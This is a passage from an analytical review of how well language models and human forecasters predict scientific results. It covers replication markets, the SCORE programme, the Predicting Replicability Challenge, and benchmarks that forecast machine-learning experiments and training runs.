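Halving the predictions corrects them only if the exaggeration is fairly constant, and it may not be. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects* (2024) reran 156 experiments from psychology and management with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 in place of people. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects but made effects two to three times too large. They reproduced only 46% to 63% of interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. The models may exaggerate effects because they take account of every word of the text, whereas many survey participants skim it. If so,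 the right correction would depend on how closely people read in a particular study, and a team would need past results from similar studies to estimate it.

### Megastudies and earlier comparisons

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once, with 606 effects in total. Its predictions correlated less strongly with the results than they had for the survey experiments, but about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did. taz describes the megastudies as field experiments, and people's actions may be harder to predict than their survey answers.

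Another possible explanation is statistical. The interventions in a megastudy usually share a goal, so their true effects may differ very little. Suppose the measured effects have random errors with a standard deviation of one point. If the true effects also have a standard deviation of one point, the predictions of a forecaster who knew every true effect exactly would have a correlation of only 0.71 with the measured effects. If the true effects had a standard deviation of three points, the correlation would be 0.95. The experts' similar scores fit both explanations. To tell them apart, a tester would have to estimate the highest possible correlation in each study and compare the model's correlation with it.

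Earlier studies had conflicting results, partly because they used different models. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, the combined forecasts of 119 experts at 0.87, and GPT-3.5's at only 0.07. All the effects came from one experiment, so these correlations are weak evidence of how either model would do on others. Still, the large gap between the two models may help explain why ChatGPT, when Lehr (2024) tested it, could simulate known results but had little success in predicting highly novel data.

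According to *The AI interviewer*, a later paper that summarises the work, Chen and colleagues report about 78% accuracy in predicting the outcomes of 276 field experiments in economics. The studies came from the economics literature, so the model may have memorised some results. Always predicting the most common outcome might also have been nearly as accurate, depending on how often that outcome occurred.

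Models can also learn from the raw data of past experiments. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, which improved the models' simulations of studies they had not seen. The main measure is how closely the distribution of simulated answers matches that of people's answers. A model could improve on this measure without getting better at predicting the difference between two conditions, which is usually what the experimenter wants to know.

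### Why confidence was informative in BrainBench but not in SciPredict

In BrainBench, models were right more often when they were more confident, but this wasn't true in SciPredict. The two tests differ in several ways that could explain the discrepancy.

| | BrainBench | SciPredict |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Choice between two abstracts | Choice among options, written prediction or number |
| Measure of confidence | Difference in perplexity | Model's own rating from 1 to 5 |
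| Models' accuracy | About 81% on average | 14–26% |
| Models | Open-weight, from 2022 and 2023 | Mostly commercial, from 2025 |

The main reason is probably how confidence was measured. Luo and colleagues divided each model's answers into equal-sized groups, from least to most confident. A model that rates itself can give almost every answer a 4 or a 5, and Gemini 3 Pro's average of 4.42 suggests that it usually did. This bunching makes a weak relationship between confidence and accuracy hard to detect. If a model gives 200 answers a 4 and 200 a 5, and is right about 20% of the time, the difference in accuracy between the two groups has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

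The rating scale can't be the whole problem, because the experts' ratings on it were informative. The models may have useful information about their own reliability that their ratings don't reflect, as some of the work on internal readouts suggests. Neither team tested this by applying both measures to the same questions. The test would be fairly easy with SciPredict's five open-weight models. A tester could calculate the probability each model assigns to each option on the roughly 160 multiple-choice questions, then check whether accuracy rises with that probability.

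SciPredict's difficulty can't be the whole explanation either. The experts found the questions about as hard as the models did, and their ratings still separated right answers from wrong ones. Their ratings also separated the models' right answers from wrong ones, so the models' successes weren't random. But difficulty could weaken the relationship between confidence and accuracy by increasing the share of correct answers that are lucky, because even a model that reports its confidence honestly can't give its lucky guesses higher confidence than its unlucky ones. If a model can reliably answer 10% of four-option questions and guesses the rest, it will be right on 32.5% of them, and more than two-thirds of its correct answers will be lucky guesses. If it can reliably answer 62% of two-option questions and guesses the rest, it will be right on 81% of them, and less than a quarter of its correct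 answers will be lucky guesses.

When Sehwag and colleagues removed the options from multiple-choice questions and asked for a written prediction instead, accuracy fell in nearly every family of models. This doesn't show whether the options also made confidence more informative, but comparing the models' confidence ratings with and without the options would.

The choice of models may matter too, because training a model for conversation can distort the confidence it states. BrainBench included conversational versions, and their accuracy also rose with confidence, so this training evidently doesn't destroy the information in a model's word probabilities. But those versions are much older than the SciPredict models, which may differ.

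BrainBench's measure may also have been informative because some edits are easier to spot than others. A clumsy edit makes the altered abstract look odd, which widens the difference in perplexity and makes the item easier, so confidence would rise with accuracy. This wouldn't help a researcher asking about a future experiment, because there would be no edited text to spot. A tester could reduce this effect by writing the possible outcomes as short, plain statements that differ only in the finding. Collecting both word probabilities and ratings for those statements would also show which measure was the better guide.

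## Predicting whether published findings replicate: SCORE and prediction markets

BrainBench and SciPredict asked different kinds of questions and measured confidence in different ways. Replication forecasts are more uniform because the forecaster always gives the probability that a published claim will hold up in new data. Researchers in the social and behavioural sciences have collected many of these forecasts, first from people and later from machines.

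### How a replication market works

A prediction market on a replication offers contracts that pay a fixed amount, say 1, if the replication succeeds and nothing if it fails. A trader who thinks the claim has a 70% chance of replicating should buy when the price is below 0.70 and bet against replication when it is above, and her trades push the price towards her estimate. The organisers read the final price as the probability that the claim will replicate. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* credits Robin Hanson with first suggesting trading on scientific results, in *Could gambling save science?*

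In a small market there may be nobody to take the other side of a trade, so a computer program can do it. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, used a formula called the logarithmic market scoring rule. If a trader moves the price from p to q, her profit is

b × ln(q / p) if the replication succeeds

b × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p)) if it fails

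where ln is the natural logarithm and b is a constant that determines how much money it takes to move the price.

In a hypothetical trade, b is 100 points, the price is 0.50, and a psychologist believes the claim has a 70% chance of replicating. She buys about 40.5 contracts for 22.3 points, which moves the price to 0.60. If the replication succeeds, she receives 40.5 points, a profit of 18.2. If it fails, she loses the 22.3 points. By her own estimate, her expected profit is 0.7 × 18.2 − 0.3 × 22.3, or about 6 points. Moving the price to 0.70 would raise her expected profit to 8 points, but moving it to 0.80 would lower her expected profit to 5. Her expected profit is therefore highest when she moves the price to match her own estimate.

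Real traders often stop earlier because they have little money or dislike risk. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, gave each participant $50 to spread over a dozen or more markets. Traders can also share a mistaken belief, and the price will then reflect it.

### A market price can't replace the outcome

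A completed replication provides ground truth, while a market price is a human forecast of what a replication would find. The two are easy to confuse because a dataset may list both as numbers beside the same claim. A tester who wants many questions may also be tempted to use prices as answers for claims without replications, since SCORE gathered forecasts for about 3,000 claims but completed replications of only 274.

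Scoring a model against market prices would measure its agreement with the traders. Suppose the market price is on the correct side of 0.50 for 73% of claims. A model that predicted every outcome correctly would agree with the market on only 73% of claims, whereas a model that copied all the traders' mistakes would agree on 100%. TASTE has the same weakness, because it scores models by their agreement with experienced researchers.

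Prices are still useful as an expert baseline, and they can help researchers choose which claims to replicate. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, forecasters priced 41 experiments and the researchers replicated 26. The other 15 have prices but no replication results, so they can't show whether a model's predictions were right.

### What the earlier markets achieved

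*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four forecasting projects that covered 103 replications. The final market price was on the correct side of 0.50 for 73% of the replications, compared with 66% for the average survey answer. Market prices implied a replication rate 14 percentage points higher than the actual rate.

A much simpler method, based only on the original p-value, did about as well as the markets. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. In the pooled data, 74% of the claims with an original p-value below 0.005 replicated, but only 28% of the significant results above that threshold did. Predicting success for the first group and failure for the second would therefore have been right about 73% of the time. The market prices did contain some further information, because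 they correlated more strongly with the outcomes (0.58) than the p-value rule did (0.46).

In *Predicting replicability*, a blog post about these results, Twardy notes that a simple p-value model makes different predictions from the markets. He thought 80% to 90% accuracy should be possible, partly because the traders in these one-off markets had received no feedback. He led Replication Markets, one of SCORE's two forecasting teams, and guessed at the time that it had probably done worse than the earlier markets.

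Trading doesn't always improve on the p-value. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* describes a market whose organisers used p-values to set the starting prices. Those prices classified 76% of the replications correctly, and the final prices 69%. In the same study, a separate team asked groups to discuss the claims, and experienced forecasters classified 61% correctly, compared with 69% for beginners. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they give no sign that trading or experience helped.

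Chandrashekar and colleagues ran their markets in 2019 and 2020 on 28 findings from social psychology and decision making, most of them well known. Sixteen of the findings (57%) replicated, while the average price was 0.70. The prices were on the correct side of 0.50 for 18 findings, but predicting success every time would have been right for 16. The Brier score was 0.22, slightly better than the 0.245 from predicting the true replication rate for every finding. The correlation between prices and outcomes was 0.08 in the first set of markets and 0.56 in the second, which shows how much correlations can vary in samples of 12 and 16. The researchers did not preregister their analysis, and they recommend reading the results together with those of other studies.

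Market prices and survey averages had a correlation of 0.82 in this study and 0.90 in the study of online experiments, so markets may not be worth the extra effort. Participants answered the survey before they traded, though, and the prospect of trading may have improved their answers. Even so, someone who needs an expert baseline for an AI can probably get most of the benefit of a market by asking specialists for probabilities and averaging them.

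### SCORE's replications and human forecasts

SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) began in 2019 with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its programme manager, Adam Russell, wanted a kind of credit score for science so that policymakers would know which findings they could rely on (The New York Times, 2026). The programme took claims from 3,900 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018, in fields including psychology, economics and criminology, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

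Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, report that teams started replications for 198 of 1,500 eligible papers and finished 164. By the usual criterion, a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original, 49% of the papers replicated. Some papers contributed several claims, and 55% of the 274 claims replicated when each was counted separately. Effects were also smaller in the replications, with a median correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies.

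Two teams collected human forecasts. Replication Markets combined paid surveys with prediction markets. The repliCATS project, which Fiona Fidler leads at the University of Melbourne, used a procedure called the IDEA protocol, in which each participant judged a claim, discussed it with a group, and then judged it again. The team combined the judgments mathematically and did not require the group to reach a consensus.

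*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* covers forecasts for 3,000 papers, but scores them against only 37 replications.

| Team | Median AUC (range) | Median accuracy (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Replication Markets | 0.76 (0.72–0.82) | 73% (68–76%) |
| repliCATS | 0.76 (0.68–0.81) | 68% (59–78%) |

AUC here is the chance that a claim that replicated had a higher forecast than one that didn't. The ranges presumably come from different ways of combining the individual judgments. repliCATS alone used 38, according to *repliCATS-SCORE*. With 38 methods and 37 outcomes, at least one method is likely to look good by luck, so the medians are a better guide than the best results. The accuracies of 76% and 78% in the press release are the top ends of the two ranges.

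With 37 replications, the medians also have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points for accuracy and 0.16 for AUC. The five-point gap between the teams amounts to about two claims. The forecasts were very probably better than guesses, and they agree with the earlier markets, but they can't show whether trading or discussion works better. The thousands of other forecasts don't reduce this uncertainty, because the teams had no outcomes to compare them with.

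### Three machine systems that learned from human forecasts

SCORE also included three automated systems. A group at Pennsylvania State University built Synthetic Markets, in which bots trade with one another. The University of Southern California developed MACROSCORE, and TwoSix Technologies developed A+. Between them, the systems used features of each paper, networks of related facts and the structure of the paper's argument.

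According to *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability*, the three systems failed to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't. Their developers had designed them to predict human experts' assessments, which were much more plentiful than replications. The systems matched the spread of those assessments to a modest degree, as we might expect if they had learned which probabilities people tend to give but not what makes a claim replicate. But the human forecasts contained some information about the outcomes, so a system that reproduced them closely should have picked up some of it. The systems therefore probably imitated the experts poorly, in addition to being designed to predict the wrong thing.

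An earlier bot market had looked much more promising. Penn State's Institute for Computational and Data Sciences reported accuracy of about 90%, but the market gave a score for only 68 of 192 papers. Random guesses on the other 124 would have brought its accuracy over the whole set down to about 64%. Letting a system abstain is reasonable if the user can handle the remaining papers another way, but a tester should then report how many papers the system scored as well as its accuracy.

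The strongest language models came later, so this failure is weak evidence about current AI. The challenge that COS launched in 2025 is more informative because entrants could use newer methods to predict outcomes they couldn't look up.

### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

Entrants could use language models, agents or any other automated method. For each claim, they received details of the paper, the wording of the claim and, where available, the effect size and p-value (Center for Open Science, *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, 2025). One claim was that people feel more pressed for time when they see more conflict between their goals. Teams answered with a probability of replication. Under the competition's rules, they could submit up to three sets of forecasts, and only a team's best set in each round counted for prizes.

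COS supplied training outcomes from earlier replication projects. The test outcomes in the first two rounds came from SCORE, which had not yet published them. SCORE's results came out on 1 April 2026, three weeks before the third round was due to open, so they could not have been a fair test for that round. COS used the Replicability Project: Health Behavior instead.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
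|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Difference in replication rate between the highest-rated and lowest-rated fifths of claims | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

In the first round, every team scored worse than it would have by giving each claim a 50% chance of replicating. This can happen even if a team's forecasts are right on average. If the forecasts contain no information and half of the claims replicate, a team that gives 35% to half of the claims and 65% to the rest will score about 0.27. The claims the teams rated highest replicated only slightly more often than those they rated lowest.

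The p-value rule from the earlier markets might have helped here. On the 103 pooled replications, giving claims with p-values below 0.005 a 0.74 chance of replicating and the others 0.28 would have scored about 0.20. That score is somewhat optimistic, because the two probabilities come from the same replications. Either the teams didn't use such a rule or it worked poorly on SCORE's claims.

The teams did much better in the second round. About 78% of the highest-rated fifth of claims replicated, compared with 33% of the lowest-rated fifth. A preprint on the first two rounds, also called *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, reports that median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and median accuracy from 51% to 63%. Calibration also improved, although COS found that claims with the highest forecasts still replicated less often than the teams expected.

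Between the rounds, COS released the 132 outcomes from the first, so teams could train on replications from the same programme as the test. Seven of the 15 teams in the later round were new, and the returning teams had time to improve their methods. The results don't show how much each change contributed. A system trained on SCORE's outcomes could have learned which kinds of claims replicate in general, or only how SCORE's replications tended to turn out.

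The third round partly tests this, because the claims came from another project. COS suggests that calibration may account for more of the decline than discrimination does, and that the lower replication rate may be one reason. The teams had seen rates of 52% and 55%, so their forecasts may have been about ten points too high on average. But if forecasts are otherwise unbiased, raising them all by ten points adds only 0.1², or 0.01, to the Brier score. That would move a team from 0.245 to 0.255, but it wouldn't account for the much higher scores some teams received. Those teams must also have been overconfident about particular claims or poor at distinguishing claims that would replicate from those that wouldn't.

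The lower rate may itself be due to chance. With only 41 claims, the observed 46% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the underlying rates in the second and third rounds could easily be the same. The drop in discrimination from 45 points to 32 is equally uncertain, because a fifth of 41 claims is only about eight. This is too little evidence to conclude that the methods failed to transfer to health research. They still ranked the claims fairly well, though their probabilities were less reliable than in the second round.

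Counting only each team's best set also makes the results look better than they are. Suppose a team's three sets are no better than a constant 0.5, and each has an even chance of scoring below 0.25 by luck. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would score below 0.25 is seven in eight. The real sets were probably similar to one another, which reduces this effect, but some of the eight teams that beat 0.25 in the third round may have had no advantage over the baseline. This kind of luck can't explain the second round, in which nearly all individual models beat the baseline.

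These forecasts would be more useful to a funder choosing which claims to retest than to a policymaker who needs the probability that a particular claim will replicate. The funder can use the ranking even if all the probabilities are too high, but the policymaker would have to correct them using replication outcomes from the new field. Estimating that field's replication rate to within ten percentage points would take about 100 replications.

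It isn't clear whether automated methods now match people. The best second-round models did about as well as or better than earlier attempts to predict whether the same claims would replicate, depending on which attempts the preprint compared them with. The median AUC of 0.66 is lower than the 0.76 for human forecasters, but the human figure comes from only 37 replications and a different set of claims. Brian Nosek, who heads COS, told The New York Times in April 2026 that AI was "picking up some kind of signal" but would have to get much more accurate before people could use it on its own. COS promised a fuller analysis of the challenge for autumn 2026 but doesn't appear to have published it yet.

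### Markets with both people and bots

Chakravorti and colleagues tested whether people and machines forecast better together. They trained trading bots on 402 earlier replications, using 41 features of each claim and its paper, such as the statistics, authors and journal. In April 2023, they ran markets on 30 SCORE replications whose results were still private, five from each of six fields. Ninety-seven researchers took part. Each received $25 to trade with in each market and could keep what they had at the end of one market, which the organisers chose at random. Each bot had $500.

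The paper concludes that, with some exceptions, the hybrid markets matched or outperformed the bots alone. This conclusion is based mainly on mean absolute error, the average distance between the price and the outcome. Readers can calculate other measures from the final prices in the paper.

| Forecast | Correct out of 30 | Mean absolute error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots alone | 17 | 0.47 | 0.249 |
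| People and bots | 16 | 0.45 | 0.246 |
| 50% for every claim | – | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 57% for every claim | 17 | 0.49 | 0.246 |
| 100% for every claim | 17 | 0.43 | 0.433 |

The bots' prices all lay between 0.61 and 0.76, which amounts to predicting that every claim would replicate. Seventeen did, or 57%. Adding people made the prices vary more, but the hybrid markets scored no better than a forecaster who gave every claim a 57% chance. Mean absolute error is a poor measure here because it rewards a forecaster for exaggerating whenever one outcome is more likely than the other. As the last row shows, it ranks absolute certainty about every claim above both markets. The Brier score penalises that exaggeration heavily.

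In economics, sociology and psychology, the team also ran markets with people alone. On those 15 claims, the people's prices were on the correct side of 0.50 nine times, the hybrid prices seven times and the bots' prices eight times. Their Brier scores were 0.244, 0.258 and 0.262, respectively. Fifteen claims are far too few to show that adding bots made the people's forecasts worse, but these results don't suggest that it made them better.

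The training data may be part of the problem. Of the 402 replications, 252 came from psychology and only five from education, six from political science and eight from sociology. The bots also traded on a fixed list of features, whereas a modern language model can read the whole paper. Repeating the experiment with current models and a few hundred private outcomes would be a much better test of whether people and AI complement each other at this task. Instead of a market, the test could use the regression that combined people's confidence with a model's on BrainBench.

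### A replication is an imperfect answer key

Researchers can disagree about whether a completed replication succeeded. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The lowest rate came from counting a replication as successful if the original effect fell within the replication's confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the new data. The highest came from combining the old and new results and testing for an effect in the combined result, which favours success because the original study had already found an effect.

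Whether an ordinary result counts as replicated can depend on the criterion. Suppose the original study found a correlation of 0.25 in 206 people, and the replication found 0.10 in 545. These are the median correlations and sample sizes in SCORE, though they may not occur together in any one study. The replication succeeds on the usual criterion because it is statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. It also succeeds when we combine the two studies. But it fails on the strictest criterion because its confidence interval, about 0.02 to 0.18, excludes the original 0.25.

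A model that predicted a real but much smaller effect would have been right about this case, yet a tester might mark it right or wrong depending on the criterion. The tester should therefore choose the criterion before seeing any results and tell it to the forecasters. Asking for the size of the effect as well as the probability of success would also help. Chandrashekar and colleagues similarly recommend that replication studies always report how large the new effect is relative to the original, as well as whether it was significant.

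A replication can fail even though the original claim is true. Most SCORE replications had a nearly 100% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, but many true effects are probably smaller. If the real correlation is 0.10, a study of 545 people will miss significance about 35% of the time, and those replications will count as failures.

This also limits how well anyone can forecast. A forecaster who knew that the true correlation was 0.10 should still give the replication only a 65% chance of success, and would get an average Brier score of about 0.23 on claims like that. COS's target of scores consistently below 0.20 can be met only if enough of the claims are easier to predict, either because there is no effect or because the effect is large. Anyone setting a target for an AI should first estimate the best possible score on the set of claims it will forecast.

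Replications also differ from the original studies in ways that may affect the results. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. Researchers repeating it today must choose between Obama, the current president and the leader of the participants' own country. If the replication fails, the claim may be false, or the researchers may have changed something it depended on. In about 10% of SCORE's papers, the replication found a significant result with the opposite pattern. If there were no effect, chance would produce this about 2.5% of the time, so some of the failures probably reflect real differences between the studies.

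A successful replication also doesn't prove that the original interpretation was right. Suppose a survey finds that people who own dogs are happier, and a new survey finds the same. If richer people are both happier and more likely to own dogs, wealth could explain both results. A model that predicted a successful replication would be scored as correct even if its prediction relied on the false assumption that dogs make people happy.

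SCORE's claims are also a selective sample. The programme included only positive findings, and teams replicated those they had the time and money to test. Forecasting these claims well is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster can predict null results or the results of very expensive experiments. Journals have tightened their rules on sharing data and code since 2018, so newer papers may replicate more often, and a model that learned its probabilities from SCORE could underestimate how often they do.

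SCORE also checked research in ways other than replication. Some teams repeated the original analysis on the original data, and got at least approximately the same result for 74% of 143 papers. For another 100 papers, independent analysts chose their own reasonable methods for analyzing the original data. Only 34% of their reanalyses came within a narrow range of the original effect, although 74% reached the same conclusion. The Center for Open Science reports that the programme's various measures of repeatability and credibility were only weakly related to one another. A model that forecasts replications well may therefore be much worse at judging whether a paper's analysis is sound. Testing that judgment requires scoring it against reanalyses.

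## Predicting machine-learning and alignment experiments

Machine-learning experiments are probably the best material available for testing the AI judgment that alignment researchers might rely on. Their methods are closer to those of alignment research than the methods of social-science replications are, because alignment researchers also fine-tune models (train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples), change the training data and measure how behaviour changes. Many of these experiments need only minutes of computer time, while replications in social science can take months. A laboratory can also keep the results private until it has collected predictions. However, most published tests cover benchmark scores rather than a model's honesty or aims.

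### Picking the better of two ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* turned published AI research into choices between two methods with the same goal, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules. Forecasters read descriptions of both and predicted which one did better on most of the benchmarks. Both methods in a pair came from the same paper, so the researchers were more likely to have tested them under similar conditions. The study left out ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.

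Each of the 1,585 test pairs includes at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, the training cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The prediction system could search only for papers from before that date. Sixteen students checked the automatically extracted descriptions and labels against the original papers, and the rate of wrong labels fell from 11% in the first round of cross-checks to 2.5% in the fourth. These controls are fairly strong, but they rely on OpenAI's stated cutoff being accurate, and GPT-4.1 came out about ten months after that date.

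GPT-4.1 chose correctly 51.9% of the time before the researchers trained it on 6,000 older pairs of ideas, and 77% of the time afterwards. If leaked results explained the 77%, the untrained version should probably have done better too. The researchers asked each question twice, with the ideas in a different order, and marked the answer wrong if the model changed its choice. Under this rule, a forecaster who flipped a coin each time would score 25%, and one who guessed once and kept that answer would score 50%. Whether untrained models are no better than random guessing, as the paper describes them, therefore depends on the kind of guessing.

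The researchers also checked whether the system relied on superficial features of the winning ideas, such as heavy use of mathematics. Across 289 such features, its accuracy averaged 81% when the feature pointed to the better idea and 69% when it pointed to the worse one. The system apparently uses some of these cues but doesn't depend on them.

For a human comparison, 25 specialists in language processing judged 45 pairs, with five people judging each pair and spending about nine minutes per judgment. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). If the two made mistakes independently, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in five. Using only the best specialist on each topic would have given a human score of 60%, although the researchers picked those specialists using the same 45 answers. The study is good evidence that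 people find the task hard, but it only weakly supports the claim that the system is better at it.

The most relevant test used unpublished ideas for new ways of prompting language models, half from an AI agent and half from human researchers. Other researchers carried out the experiments, which took an average of 103 hours per idea. Excluding ties, the system correctly predicted whether the idea would beat its baseline in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). Random guessing would land at least this far from 50%, in either direction, about one time in six. The paper gives no score for a simple rule such as "the new idea wins", so the system may not have beaten that rule.

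Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, tried the same kind of choice with a much smaller model. They took 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards and trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. As before, an answer counted as an error if it changed when the order of the pair changed. The trained model scored 77.1% on the main test, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without this training and 20–25% for the original Qwen3.

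However, the main test set isn't split by date. No idea appears in both the training and test sets, but they cover the same years and many of the same leaderboards. Some of the papers may have been in the models' pretraining data, and the trained model could also have learned what tends to win on a particular leaderboard. The trained model's score fell to 45.7% on 705 pairs from other fields, with papers from 2024 onwards, while GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Most of the trained model's advantage therefore seems specific to the kind of pairs it was trained on.

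Another version of the model did best on outside questions, scoring 49.1% on the other fields and 67.5% on the test set from the 2025 study. Mule and colleagues compare the 67.5% with an untrained GPT-4.1's 51.4%, but the trained GPT-4.1 system had scored 77% on nearly the same set. This version also tended to give superficial reasons, such as that one idea was more recent, even when the descriptions contained no dates. This is a warning for researchers who have to judge a prediction by its explanation.

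### Predicting how much an idea will help

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked for a prediction of each idea's actual score rather than a choice between two ideas, which doesn't show whether either is worth the computer time. They started with a working but mediocre solution to each of eight old competitions on Kaggle, a data-science contest website. The tasks included identifying dog breeds, detecting toxic comments and predicting taxi fares. Three AI models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3) proposed changes, wrote the code and ran it, then built further changes on the results. This produced 288 ideas, of which 269 were usable.

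Five models then predicted the new score. They could read the task, the existing code and its score, the idea and the exact change to the code. To compare tasks scored on different scales, the researchers divided each change in score by the standard deviation of the changes on that task. They fitted a straight line to the predicted and actual changes. R² is the square of the correlation between the two, so it is 1 if all the points lie on the line and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

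| Model | R² | Correct direction | Predicted change per unit of actual change | Actual change per unit of predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

With an R² of 0.49, Opus 5.5's ranking of ideas would be quite useful to a team that can run only a few experiments. If predictions and outcomes follow a bell curve, the top-ranked idea will deliver, on average, about 70% (the square root of 0.49) of the best idea's gain over the average idea.

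All five models underestimated large changes. When an idea moved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 and Kimi K3 about 0.5. Even an ideal forecaster with incomplete information would do this, because large changes often depend partly on luck or on details that nobody could foresee. But a researcher deciding what to run knows only the prediction, and needs to know how much the score changes for each unit of predicted change. The table's last column shows this, calculated by dividing R² by the published slope. By this measure, the models exaggerated. For each extra standard deviation that Opus 5.5 predicted, the score changed by only about 0.8.

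The direction scores should also be compared with simple baselines. The researchers had asked for half the ideas to improve the score and half to worsen it while still looking plausible. About 43% of the ideas improved it, so always predicting "worse" would have been right at most 57% of the time. Always predicting that an idea would have its intended effect would have been right up to about 74% of the time. Opus 5.5 beat this second baseline without being told the intended effects, while the two weakest models matched it or did slightly worse. Including ideas meant to worsen the score probably made the test easier than a researcher's usual choice among ideas that were all proposed in the hope that they would help.

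Accuracy varied widely by task. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on toxic comments and 0.39 on dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.81 on a task with tabular data to 0.02 on identifying leaves. With only about 34 ideas per task, one or two large changes can dominate these figures. In a task to predict which online requests for free pizza succeeded, one idea was to add a column naming the giver. A request without a giver presumably failed, so this column largely reveals the answer, and adding it improved the score by 2.75 standard deviations. Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 2.96, whereas Kimi K3 expected the score to get worse. The competitions are also old and well documented, so a model may remember which tricks work on them even though the experiments were new.

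Bansal and colleagues found no evidence that models favoured their own ideas. A model's predictions for its own proposals were only 0.01 standard deviations higher than other models' predictions, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.08. This is encouraging for using the same AI to propose experiments and choose among them, but the test covered three models, and they couldn't influence the ideas' results by predicting optimistically. More reasoning improved the three strongest models' predictions, raising Opus 5.5's R² from 0.35 to 0.49. The experimental results depended little on which model wrote the code. When Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 carried out the same 66 ideas, their results were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other for 58 of them.

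The researchers ran each idea only once, so we don't know how much of the unexplained half is random variation that no forecaster could predict. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) estimated the random variation in their own test, *TasteVal*, by repeating 24 experiments nine times each. The test uses 1,173 experiments that models and human experts proposed while working on four machine-learning tasks, which the researchers have kept private so that later models can take the same test. Forecasters read each new experiment and the scores of earlier ones in the same project.

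Jaffe and Sherburn scaled each error by how much scores had typically moved between consecutive experiments in the project. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61, and repeating the best score so far gave 0.56. Because of noise, even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21. The best models have closed about half the gap between 0.61 and 0.21. This shows real skill, but comparing the models only with repeating the last score, the weaker baseline, would overstate it a little. The design is a good template for alignment experiments because it combines private questions, simple baselines and a measured limit on accuracy.

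### Reading the start of a training run

Researchers often decide whether to continue an experiment after watching it begin. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested this with 682 public training runs. Forecasters got the first 20% of each run's results, its settings, a description and parts of the code, and predicted the rest. The skill score is

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of repeating the last value)

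so a perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast that is no better than repeating the last value scores 0. The study averages the error ratios over many runs before subtracting them from 1.

| Type of run | Best language model | Best curve-fitting method |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs shared by the public, with sparser records | 0.31 | 0.07 |

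The curve-fitting methods extend the line without using any information about the experiment. They did almost as well as the best language model on initial training, so a high score there is weak evidence of research judgment. The difference was larger for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards and results are much noisier. Giving Claude Opus 5 descriptions and code raised its skill on these runs from 0.33 to 0.43, which suggests that it was using some knowledge of how training works.

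None of the methods reliably identified runs that were going to fail. When the failure was still 10% of the run's planned length away, the language models ranked a failing run as riskier than a healthy one only 61–67% of the time. With one false alarm allowed for every five healthy runs, no general method caught half of the failures. Good forecasts of ordinary runs don't guarantee good warnings of failure, so an AI's ability to give those warnings needs a separate test.

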